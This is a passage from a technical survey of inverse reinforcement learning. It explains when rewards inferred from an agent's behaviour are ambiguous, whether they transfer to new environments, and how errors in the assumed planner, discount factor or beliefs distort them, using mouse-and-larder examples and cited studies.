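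This is right for predicting and copying behaviour, and later work supports it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that rewards that differ by shaping and a positive factor rank all policies, from worst to best, in the same order. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that these changes amount to multiplying the total reward of every trajectory from a given starting state by the same positive factor and adding the same constant. An agent's behaviour leaves open how that total is divided among the steps, along with its unit and baseline.

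But prediction is only one use for a reward. Rawat and Rust recall that Ng and Russell wanted to infer rewards both to build agents that perform well and to model how people and animals learn. Amin and Singh mention a psychologist who wants to understand a mouse's motives. It matters to that psychologist whether the mouse likes being in the larder or likes entering it. If a reward is supposed to describe what the mouse enjoys at each moment, these are different claims, even though an optimal mouse would behave the same way in either case.

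Shaping can also reverse a judgement about where an agent is better off. The original mouse's expected total is 2 if it starts in the larder and 1.5 if it starts in the nest. Giving the larder a potential of 1 lowers the larder total to 1 and leaves the nest total at 1.5. The two versions of the mouse make the same choices in every environment with that discount factor, but the original is better off starting in the larder and the shaped version in the nest. Someone deciding where to put the mouse for its own good would need to know which version they had.

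The scale matters when one decision affects several agents. Suppose two softmax mice want different rooms heated, but only one room can be heated. In the original box, one mouse makes the better choice 95% of the time and the other 68%. If both have λ = 1, the first mouse's preference is four times as strong, which is a reason to heat the room it wants. But if the first mouse has λ = 0.25, their preferences are equally strong and the first mouse is only more consistent. Assuming the same λ for everyone therefore gives more weight to those who choose more consistently. The choice of λ doesn't change how well the model fits each mouse's behaviour, but it does affect which room to heat.

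Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour. A mouse makes the same choices with rewards of 1 and 2 as with rewards of −2 and −1, so its choices don't show whether its life in the box is good or bad. The constant can still matter to someone deciding whether to breed more mice for the same box.

If a reward is only a summary of choices, it is reasonable to say that when no behaviour could ever distinguish two rewards, there is no fact about which one the agent has. But a reward in this sense cannot also measure pleasure or welfare. Anyone who wants to use it to measure them needs other evidence, such as what a person says about an experience or how an animal's body responds to one, and has to defend the link between that evidence and the reward.

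## Does the remaining ambiguity spoil predictions in a new environment?

To predict an agent, an observer does not need to know which of the rewards that fit its behavior is the agent's own, as long as they all lead to the same prediction. Whether they do depends on what the observer has seen and what they want to predict. Skalse and colleagues give a simple way to compare the two.

### When ambiguity is harmless

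All possible rewards can be grouped by the data they would produce. However much data the observer collects, they can only find out which group contains the agent's reward. The same rewards can also be grouped by the answer they give to the observer's question, such as which policy is best. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same answer. Mathematicians then say that the first grouping refines the second.

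At the hub with two exits, an optimal agent makes the same choices under the rewards (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0.9), so an observer can't tell from its choices which reward it has. The observer can still find the best policy for the same hub, but must know which reward is correct to find the best policy after the direct passage to x closes.

The results are reassuring for planning in the old environment. An observer who sees every optimal action in every state can distinguish two rewards unless they have the same optimal policies, and planning requires only those policies. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a softmax agent's policy determines its reward up to potential shaping and a change they call redistribution, explained below. Neither affects which actions are best in that environment, so an observer can learn from a softmax agent, which sometimes chooses worse actions, and still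 compute the optimal policy for its reward. Even an optimal agent's trajectories are enough for planning from the same starting states, although they barely constrain the rewards of unvisited states.

These results assume that the agent sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best, and that the observer knows this. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere also fits the observed policy, and an observer who chose it might plan for the mouse never to leave the nest.

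### Redistribution over next states

Suppose a mouse that pushes a door gets a reward of 1 if the door opens and 0 if it sticks. The door opens six times in ten, so a push earns 0.6 on average. A second mouse gets 0 if the door opens and 1.5 if it sticks, which also averages 0.6. If their other rewards are the same, the two mice have the same Q-values and behave identically, whether as optimal or softmax agents. Redistribution is any change that alters the rewards for particular next states but keeps the average reward for every state and action.

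If we oiled the hinges so that the door opened nine times in ten, a push would then earn the first mouse an average reward of 0.9 and the second only 0.15.

The second mouse is a mild case. Let x be the reward when the door opens and y the reward when it sticks. To fit the old behaviour and also give a push an average reward of L after the oiling, x and y must satisfy

0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6  and  0.9x + 0.1y = L.

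There is a solution for every L. For L = −100, it is roughly x = −133.5 and y = 201.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a solution exists whenever an action's next-state probabilities differ between the two environments. Neither list of probabilities is then a multiple of the other, because both sum to one, so the two equations are independent. So wherever the dynamics change, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can be wrong by any amount in the new one. They conclude that no data source that depends on the reward only through Q-values can guarantee transfer, which rules out both kinds of policy. Their practical example is a robot that learns in a simulation and then works in the real world, where the dynamics are slightly different.

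But the error can be arbitrarily large only if the rewards can be too. Suppose the door's chance of opening rises from 60% to 61%. For a reward to fit the old behaviour but give a push an average reward of zero in the new environment, it needs x = −23.4 and y = 36.6. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this change in probability shifts the average by at most 0.02. An analyst who can justify such a limit therefore still has some guarantee on the size of the error when the environment changes only slightly.

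The theorem also depends on rewards of the form R(s, a, s′). If the reward is r(s, a), a push brings 0.6 whether or not the door opens, so there is no reward to redistribute between the two outcomes. Skalse and colleagues point this out in an appendix and warn that the simpler form is a substantive assumption about the agent. Here it would mean that the mouse cares about pushing but gets no immediate reward from the door's opening. Even with r(s, a), shaping can spoil a prediction, as it did when the experimenter disconnected the switch in the two-state example.

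### Comparisons between trajectories

Instead of watching an agent, an observer can show a person two trajectories and ask which is better. This leaves a different ambiguity, because each trajectory shows what happened after every action, including whether the door opened. Redistribution would change the trajectory's total reward, so the observer can detect it from the person's answers.

The person's mistakes help here. Suppose the chance of preferring a trajectory follows the softmax rule, with a known amount of randomness. If the observer can also ask about short pieces of trajectories, Skalse and colleagues show that the answers determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, including the constant. For instance, if the person prefers a transition to an empty piece 73% of the time and λ is 1, that transition has a reward of 1. If the observer can ask only about whole trajectories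 from the starting states, some shaping remains undetermined, as do the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach. Shaping does no harm as long as the discount factor stays the same, so a reward learnt this way would still give the right predictions for the oiled door.

A person who never makes mistakes reveals less, because their comparisons of outcomes show only the order. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure prize and a coin toss that yields either a prize worth 1 or nothing. The comparisons show only that the sure prize ranks between the other two outcomes. The agent should take the sure prize if it is worth 0.7 but not if it is worth 0.3, so these comparisons aren't enough even for planning in the same environment. Asking the person to compare lotteries over trajectories would show which choice is better.

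### One particular new environment

For a softmax agent with a reward r(s, a), Rolland and colleagues ask when every reward that fits the agent's policies in environments 1 and 2 also gives the right policy in environment 3. This is less demanding than identifying the reward, because the rewards that fit may differ as long as they all give the same policy in environment 3.

The test for whether predictions carry over to a new environment extends the rank test for identification. The observer builds the stacked matrix for environments 1 and 2, then the larger one for all three. Environment 3 adds d unknowns, the agent's value in each of the d states, so the rank must rise by at least d. If it rises by exactly d, the observer would learn nothing new about the reward by watching the agent in environment 3, and every reward that fits the first two policies predicts the third correctly. If it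 rises by more, some reward fits both observed policies but gives a suboptimal policy in environment 3. As with the identification test, the observer can run this test without seeing the agent in the new environment.

In the three-state example where two discount factors were not enough to identify the reward, the rank was 4. A third discount factor raised it to 8, one more than 4 + 3, so the policies under two discount factors do not always predict the policy under a third. They do if one action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action gives the same probabilities for where the agent ends up. Standing still commutes with every action, so if the agent can stand still, an observer who has seen its policies under two discount factors can predict its policy under any other, even if the reward remains ambiguous.

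The windy grid shows how useful the weaker requirement can be. It has 400 states (100 squares times four wind directions), and no number of environments is enough to identify its reward. Rolland and colleagues estimated a reward from the agent's policies under four wind distributions, and it differed from the true one. But when they used it to compute a policy for a new wind distribution, they got the same policy as the true reward gives.

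A small example suggests why four distributions were needed. Suppose the agent gets 1 for being on a certain square in a north wind and −1 for being there in a south wind. While the two winds are equally likely, the agent's expected reward there is zero, and the observer can't detect this part of its reward. If north winds become more common, the square becomes attractive and the observer's prediction fails. Observing the agent under four wind distributions, none of them a weighted combination of the others, prevents this, because the square's average rewards under those distributions determine its reward in each of the four winds.

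If the current wind and the agent's action together determine its next square, the remaining ambiguity consists of a bonus for each wind direction and shaping whose potential depends only on the square. Neither affects the agent's choices under any wind distribution. But if the wind began to push the agent two squares instead of one, the shaping could affect them. The successful prediction therefore covers changes in the wind's distribution, but not changes in how the wind moves the agent. In the investment model too, the two observed environments passed the test for predicting behavior in a third, where productivity was fifteen times as volatile as in the more volatile of the two.

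### All nearby environments

The rank test requires the observer to know the new environment in advance. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that correct predictions under all transition probabilities close to the old ones are possible only if the observer knows the reward up to a constant. However small the allowed change, there are two nearby environments such that any candidate reward differing from the true one by more than a constant gives the wrong policy in at least one of them. Watching one softmax agent in one environment is therefore never enough to guarantee correct predictions in all nearby environments when the reward r(s, a) is unrestricted.

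Their theorem also covers agents with safety limits, which make the ambiguity worse. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 chooses repeatedly between actions worth 0 and 2, but may take the better one at most 75% of the time. Without the limit, the agent would choose the better action 88% of the time, so with the limit it does so 75% of the time. An observer who knows about the limit can infer only that the better action is worth at least 1.1 more. An observer who doesn't know about it infers that the difference is only 1.1, and wrongly predicts that the agent will still choose the better action 75% of the time when the limit is lifted.

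Predictions for nearby environments can be very good without being exact. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, if the switch sometimes fails, the agent still chooses evenly under the constant reward. The table shows how the agent chooses under the lopsided reward, and how much it would lose in total if someone assumed the constant reward and chose evenly on its behalf.

| Switch works | Angle from the original environment | Chance of pressing the switch in state 1 | Total loss from choosing evenly |
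|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0° | 50.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.3° | 49.8% | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 2.7° | 48.0% | 0.008 |
| 10% | 17° | 39.5% | 0.23 |
| Never | 42° | 28.9% | 0.98 |

The two rewards give very different predictions for a disconnected switch, but almost indistinguishable ones for a switch that works half the time.

The angle in the table is the *largest principal angle* between the shaping terms of the old environment and those of the new one, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proposed in 2024 as a measure of distance between environments. If it is small, every reward change that was invisible in the old environment is almost invisible in the new one. A small angle therefore helps when transferring a reward to a new environment, though it is a disadvantage when choosing two environments to learn a reward from.

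The loss in the new environment is provably at most proportional to the larger of two quantities. The first is the amount by which the agent's observed behaviour falls short of optimal for the estimated reward, which more demonstrations can reduce. The second is D² sin² θ, where θ is the largest principal angle and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the observer considers possible. No amount of data from the old environment reduces the second quantity, but narrowing the range of candidate rewards does. In the table, the loss is between about two and four times sin² θ, so it grows roughly as the bound suggests.

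Similar transition probabilities guarantee a small angle, but the guarantee is loose. Their inequality limits the sine of the angle to at most γ/(1 − γ) times the square root of the number of states divided by the number of actions, times the distance between the two sets of transition probabilities. For the switch that works nine times in ten, this limit is 1.8, which is no restriction because a sine never exceeds 1. It is better for the observer to compute the angle directly with a standard matrix decomposition.

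### The size of the worst mistake

An observer who knows the new environment can also calculate the possible loss directly. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the comparison of groupings gives only a yes or a no, so a pair of rewards counts as a failure whether confusing them would lead to a large loss or a tiny one. They instead plan for the worst reward in the feasible set, like the cautious planner at the hub with the blocked passage, and use the loss that this plan still risks to measure how uninformative the data are for the task.

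With rewards between −1 and 1, a planner at that hub who may randomise does best by going through w five times in six, which limits the expected loss to about 1.7. If the planner also knew that R(w) is 0, going through w nine times in ten would limit it to 0.9. The grouping test gives failure as its result in both cases, whereas the limit on expected loss can be used to judge how much learning R(w) would help and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This limit may be hard to compute in larger problems, though, and Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm only estimates how much better one policy is than another.

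Another approach removes the ambiguity by assumption. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) fix the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, as economists do with an anchor action. They then bound the loss from planning in one new environment with limited data from both the old and new environments. The obvious method estimates the reward in the old environment, then uses it to plan in the new one, so errors in the estimated reward carry directly into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve both problems together, which cancels the part of the final error that is proportional to mistakes in solving the old environment's equations. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported this analysis.

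Their guarantee applies to the reward that the assumption selects. So the analyst in the two-state example who wrongly assumed that staying was worth zero in both states would mispredict what the agent does with a disconnected switch, and better estimation wouldn't correct the prediction.

How much this matters in practice depends on how different the new environments are. Villin and colleagues' tests on 1,000 new environments also included an observer who simply copied the agent's policy. The table gives the worst loss, again multiplied by 100, for observers who learned from only one environment in each collection.

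| What the observer learned | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copied policy | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Copying the agent's policy worked better in new environments than inferring a reward and planning with it, even though the usual argument for inferring a reward is that it carries over better than a policy does. Limited data may explain part of the loss. But as the training environments became more diverse, the methods that used only one of them increasingly stopped improving with more demonstrations, as one would expect if the ambiguity were the cause. When all the training environments revealed the same information about the reward, copying the policy and inferring a reward worked about equally well in those environments.

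## What happens if the assumed model of the agent is wrong?

Every positive result so far assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. Without that assumption, the observer has to infer both the reward and the *planner* from the policy alone. The planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann call it, is a rule that takes a reward and returns a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error.

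### Five explanations of one mouse

The mouse in the two-room box pushes in the nest and stays in the larder. Each row of this table explains its policy perfectly.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows the best policy | 1 for each step that ends in the larder |
| Follows the worst policy | −1 for each step that ends in the larder |
| Takes the action that pays most at once | 1 for pushing in the nest or staying in the larder, otherwise 0 |
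| Takes the action that pays least at once | −1 for pushing in the nest or staying in the larder, otherwise 0 |
| Ignores the reward and does what the mouse does | 0 everywhere |

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build the last three pairs, which they call degenerate, for any policy. The planner in the last row would fit the policy equally well with any other reward, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward.

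This is a problem for an observer who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever policy the observer picks, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss. To see why, take the reward R with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. The best policy for R is the worst for −R, so a policy's losses under R and −R add up to that gap, and one of them must be at least half of it. At the hub with two exits, with rewards between −1 and 1, the gap is 10. Tossing a coin between x and y has a worst-case loss of 5, and no other policy has a smaller one.

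### Simplicity does not pick out the true pair

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

Any planner and reward that fit the policy, including the true pair, can be turned into that policy with one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward". Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair, such as one whose planner returns this policy whatever the reward is. Such a degenerate pair is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing a pair also adds very little length, since it takes only a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner, so an agent's true reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

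The last step, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture, is that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A realistic account of a person has to specify how large each bias is and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to identify which responses are mistakes, a judgement the policy does not contain. People disagree about that judgement. When Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 what the rational choice was in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, they got different answers, and some people changed theirs after hearing an argument.

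Program length depends on the programming language, and the true pair could be the shortest of all in a language designed for that purpose. But designing that language would require already knowing the true pair. The claim about reversal does not depend on the conjecture, and it is the most serious problem, because it leaves an observer who relies on simplicity with no reason to think that the mouse likes the larder rather than hates it.

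Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because observation alone cannot supply them, and hope that a few simple ones will be enough.

Evidence about the agent's internal reasoning could also help. In the paper's example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the stronger hand. She reasons differently in the two cases, but observing the steps would identify what she wants only if we knew what each step represents. That is much harder to work out for a brain than for a program with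 labelled variables.

Another reply is that the argument applies to an observer who learns the planner and the reward together from the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning them in separate steps, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that they ran into significant practical difficulties.

### More environments help only a little

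The mouse's box shows why this ambiguity can remain even when we observe the agent in more environments, though Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove this as a separate theorem.

Suppose the experimenter fits the trapdoor that drops the mouse into the nest whenever it stands still in the larder, and the mouse starts pushing at the door. If its reward has not changed, this refutes the third and fourth explanations, which predict that it will keep standing still. It does not refute the second, because in every environment the worst policy for a mouse that hates the larder is the best policy for one that likes it.

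The fifth also survives, with a small change. The planner becomes "work out the best policy for a mouse that values the larder at 1, and follow it whatever the reward is", and the reward becomes zero. Because the planner now contains the original reward, it predicts everything the ordinary explanation predicts, including behaviour in boxes the mouse has never seen, and its program is hardly any longer. So no set of experiments can distinguish the two, even with a preference for simplicity.

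Giving the mouse a bonus reveals a little more. If the larder is worth 0.3 to it and the experimenter adds a bonus of 0.5 for being in the nest, a mouse that follows the best policy moves to the nest. A mouse that hates the larder and follows the worst policy stays where it is, to avoid the bonus. But a bonus can't reveal a compulsion, because a mouse that gets nothing from the larder but always acts as if it were worth 0.3 more than it is responds to every bonus exactly as the first mouse does.

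### Restrictions on the planner that are enough

Experiments can therefore identify a reward only if the observer first restricts the set of possible planners. Amin and Singh do this by assuming an optimal agent, and Cao and colleagues do it by assuming a softmax agent with a known λ.

Amin and Singh's experiments would also work under a much weaker restriction on the agent. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) defines a family of agents that take every action with nonzero probability and the best actions with the highest probability. Their mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. An experimenter who sees such an agent's action probabilities can identify a best action in each room by picking the most likely one, so the tournament and the bisection work as before. This restriction still excludes anyone whose usual choice is a mistake, such as a person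 who puts off a task every day and regrets it.

Other researchers have put specific biases into the planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites Evans and colleagues, who model people whose impatience is strongest for short delays, and Singh and colleagues, who model people who care about risk. These planners are more realistic, but the observer still has to choose the right one. Chan and colleagues (2021) found in experiments that a wrong planner can cause large errors in the inferred reward, which shrink as the planner becomes more accurate.

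### Which errors an observer can afford

Suppose the agent follows a planner g but the observer assumes a planner f. With unlimited data, the observer will infer some reward that produces the observed policy under f. Skalse and Abate call f *robust* to g if every such reward is equivalent to the agent's own. They also require that f give an equivalent reward when the agent does follow f, and that g never produce a policy that is impossible under f. Two rewards may count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

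The results cover three assumed agents. A Boltzmann agent is like a softmax agent except that its Q-values contain no entropy bonuses.

| Assumed agent | Errors allowed if the optimal policies must be right | Errors allowed if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | Fails even without an error |
| Boltzmann | Any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong λ |
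| Softmax | No simple description | A wrong λ |

An observer who assumes the agent is optimal must treat every action the agent takes as a best action, so a mouse that sometimes slips looks indifferent between slipping and moving as intended. A wrong λ is harmless because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive factor.

The entropy bonus can lead a softmax agent to prefer the worse option. Suppose λ = 1, γ = 0.8, and the agent must settle in one of two rooms, each with two buttons. The first room gives a reward of 0.6 per step, but one of its buttons carries a penalty of 10. The second gives 0.5 per step, and its buttons do nothing. The agent picks the second room about 91% of the time because it can press buttons at random there and collect the bonus without penalty. An observer who assumed it was a Boltzmann agent would conclude that it prefers what is in the second room.

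### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor. A follow-up paper by the same researchers, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, makes this precise by defining a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 if exactly one of them gives every policy the same value.

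The theorem applies to any environment where actions make some difference and to any planner whose policy does not change under potential shaping, which includes all three agents in the table. If the observer's discount factor differs at all from the agent's, no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true rewards is guaranteed to hold.

The original mouse shows how this can happen. It has a discount factor of 0.5 and gets 1 for each step that ends in the larder. Suppose the observer assumes 0.51. The mouse's true reward still fits its policy, but so does that reward plus 0.51Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for any potential Φ. With a potential of −200 in the larder and 0 in the nest, the reward becomes:

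| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Nest to nest | 0 |
| Nest to larder | −101 |
| Larder to larder | 99 |
| Larder to nest | 200 |

For a mouse with a discount factor of 0.51, the best policy under this reward is still to push in the nest and stay in the larder, so the fit is perfect. To see what it means for the real mouse, split the added term:

0.51Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.5Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is shaping with the true discount factor and has no effect on behaviour. The rest subtracts 2 from the reward for each step that ends in the larder, so such a step is now worth −1 instead of 1. The inferred reward therefore reverses the true ranking of the mouse's policies. An observer who planned for the mouse using this reward and the true discount factor would keep the mouse out of the larder.

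The reversal needs a very large potential, because an error of 0.01 leaves only a hundredth of the potential uncancelled. If the observer can justify a limit of 10 on the potential, the larder is still worth at least 0.9. If the reward depends only on which room the mouse is in, there is no shaping to cause an error. So the theorem describes what an unrestricted method might return, and a typical error may be much smaller. The paper acknowledges that restricting the rewards could avoid the result, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction.

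By a companion theorem, the same result holds for wrong transition probabilities, with redistribution over next states in place of shaping. An observer who thinks a door opens 60% of the time when it really opens 61% of the time faces the same problem as one who learns a reward and then reuses it after oiled hinges have changed the door's chance of opening.

The paper also proves that, for any planner that responds continuously to the reward, a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the ranking. For example, a softmax mouse with λ = 1 chooses the larder 50.2% of the time if it values it at 0.01, and 49.8% of the time if it values it at −0.01. The distance between these rewards is 1, the largest possible, because the measure ignores the strength of preferences. Mistaking one reward for the other therefore counts as a complete failure, even though both mice are almost indifferent and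 would lose very little by acting on the wrong reward.

Simulations in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gave more hopeful results. A simulated person crossed a grid towards a goal whose value the observer had to infer, past lava and a waypoint worth 1, and moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The person was short-sighted or greatly underestimated how often these slips happened, while the observer assumed the person was noisily optimal. When the person's policy was close to the one the observer expected, the error in the inferred reward was small. But the goal's value was the only number the observer had to infer, so the reward could not include the large shaping terms behind the theorem. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* criticizes the earlier paper's theory for assuming a single best-fitting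 reward, which most real problems do not have.

### Inferring the discount factor

These results would matter less if observers could measure the discount factor, but estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) notes that economists cannot infer the discount factor from choices alone, so they usually fix it at a plausible value.

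The paper studies the effect of adding an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some difference between two situations affects the agent's future but not its immediate reward. Suppose a softmax agent with λ = 1 has two steps left, and an action gives the same immediate reward in two situations but leads to a final reward that is 1 higher in the first. If the log-odds of taking the action are 0.9 higher in the first situation, the discount factor is 0.9.

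With a longer future, more than one discount factor γ may fit the observed behavior. Suppose the two situations differ only in that the action brings a gain of 5 at the next step and a loss of 5 at the step after that. This raises the log-odds by 5γ − 5γ². If the observed rise is 0.8, γ could be 0.2 or 0.8, because an impatient agent hardly cares about either event and for a patient one they nearly cancel. The paper proves that, in general, exclusion restrictions narrow the discount factor to a finite set, not a single value. In this example, a second comparison involving only the gain would identify γ, since the rise would be 1 if γ is 0.2 and 4 if it is 0.8.

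Economic theory can supply other restrictions. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) uses assumptions such as that payoffs always rise with some variable, or that they rise by less and less as the variable increases. Such assumptions give polynomial equations and inequalities in the discount factor. These can identify both the discount factor and the payoffs without requiring a known reward for one action, and sometimes identify the discount factor even when the payoffs remain ambiguous.

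All these methods assume that one discount factor describes the agent. Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but would rather wait 31 days for £110 than 30 days for £100. No single discount factor fits both choices.

### Beliefs about a maze that has just changed

An agent chooses actions based on what it believes they will do. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and point out that even methods that never estimate these probabilities make it implicitly.

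Without it, each new environment can add more unknowns than observations. In the mouse's box, a softmax agent's policy gives the observer two numbers, one for each room. The agent's beliefs involve four, because each action in each room has its own chance of leading to the larder. If the agent forms new beliefs in every altered box, each experiment adds two observations and four unknowns.

Amin and Singh's experiments are especially vulnerable to a wrong model of the agent, because they change the odds every time. Suppose the mouse learns the new odds only after the experimenter has recorded its choice, so in each experiment it acts on the odds from the previous one. Room A is worth 0.3, and p is the chance that the gamble leads to the best room.

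| Experiment | True p | p the mouse expects | Choice in A | Range inferred for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | gamble | 0–0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | gamble | 0–0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | stay | 0.125–0.25 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | stay | 0.1875–0.25 |
| 5 | 0.21875 | 0.1875 | stay | 0.21875–0.25 |

The mouse never makes a mistake given its beliefs, and the answers never contradict one another, but the final range excludes the true value. The experimenter could catch the error by letting the mouse practise and then repeating the second experiment, because this time the mouse would stay.

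*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) studies people who choose between short stretches of behaviour while misunderstanding the environment. One way of learning from these choices gives a reward that mixes what people want with what they believe, including their mistaken beliefs. In one example, the learned reward for moving left from the leftmost cell is high, although the move leaves the agent where it is and its true reward is negative.

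If the reward is known, the observer can instead infer the agent's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Anderson and colleagues inferred the players' beliefs about their chances from the directions of their serves, and attributed suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. Mu and colleagues (2025) similarly traced poor choices in laboratory experiments to beliefs that violated Bayes' rule.

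*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) turns this into a method for inferring rewards. The method first uses a person's behavior on tasks with known rewards to estimate what they believe their actions do. It then uses those beliefs, instead of the true transition probabilities, to infer what the person wants in new tasks. This makes sense for someone with a lasting misconception, such as a pilot who misjudges how quickly a craft responds. It helps much less when a maze has just changed and the person is still updating their beliefs about it.

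An alternative is to model the agent's beliefs and their errors directly. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) estimates the internal model of an agent that forages for rewards without seeing the full state of its surroundings. In a test on an agent with known internal parameters, the estimates were close to the true values. The method can also check for specific false beliefs, such as a belief that two independent food sources are linked. Animals often expect the yield of a place to change even when an experimenter keeps it fixed, so a mouse may keep exploring a maze it already knows.

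Field experiments give some evidence on how well these models predict behaviour when people's circumstances change. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, by Todd and Wolpin (2006) and by Lee and colleagues (2026), that estimated preferences from a control group alone and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. These results support using the planner and the reward together for prediction, but they can't show that each is right separately, because a model in which people have the opposite preferences and always choose what they like least would have made the same predictions.
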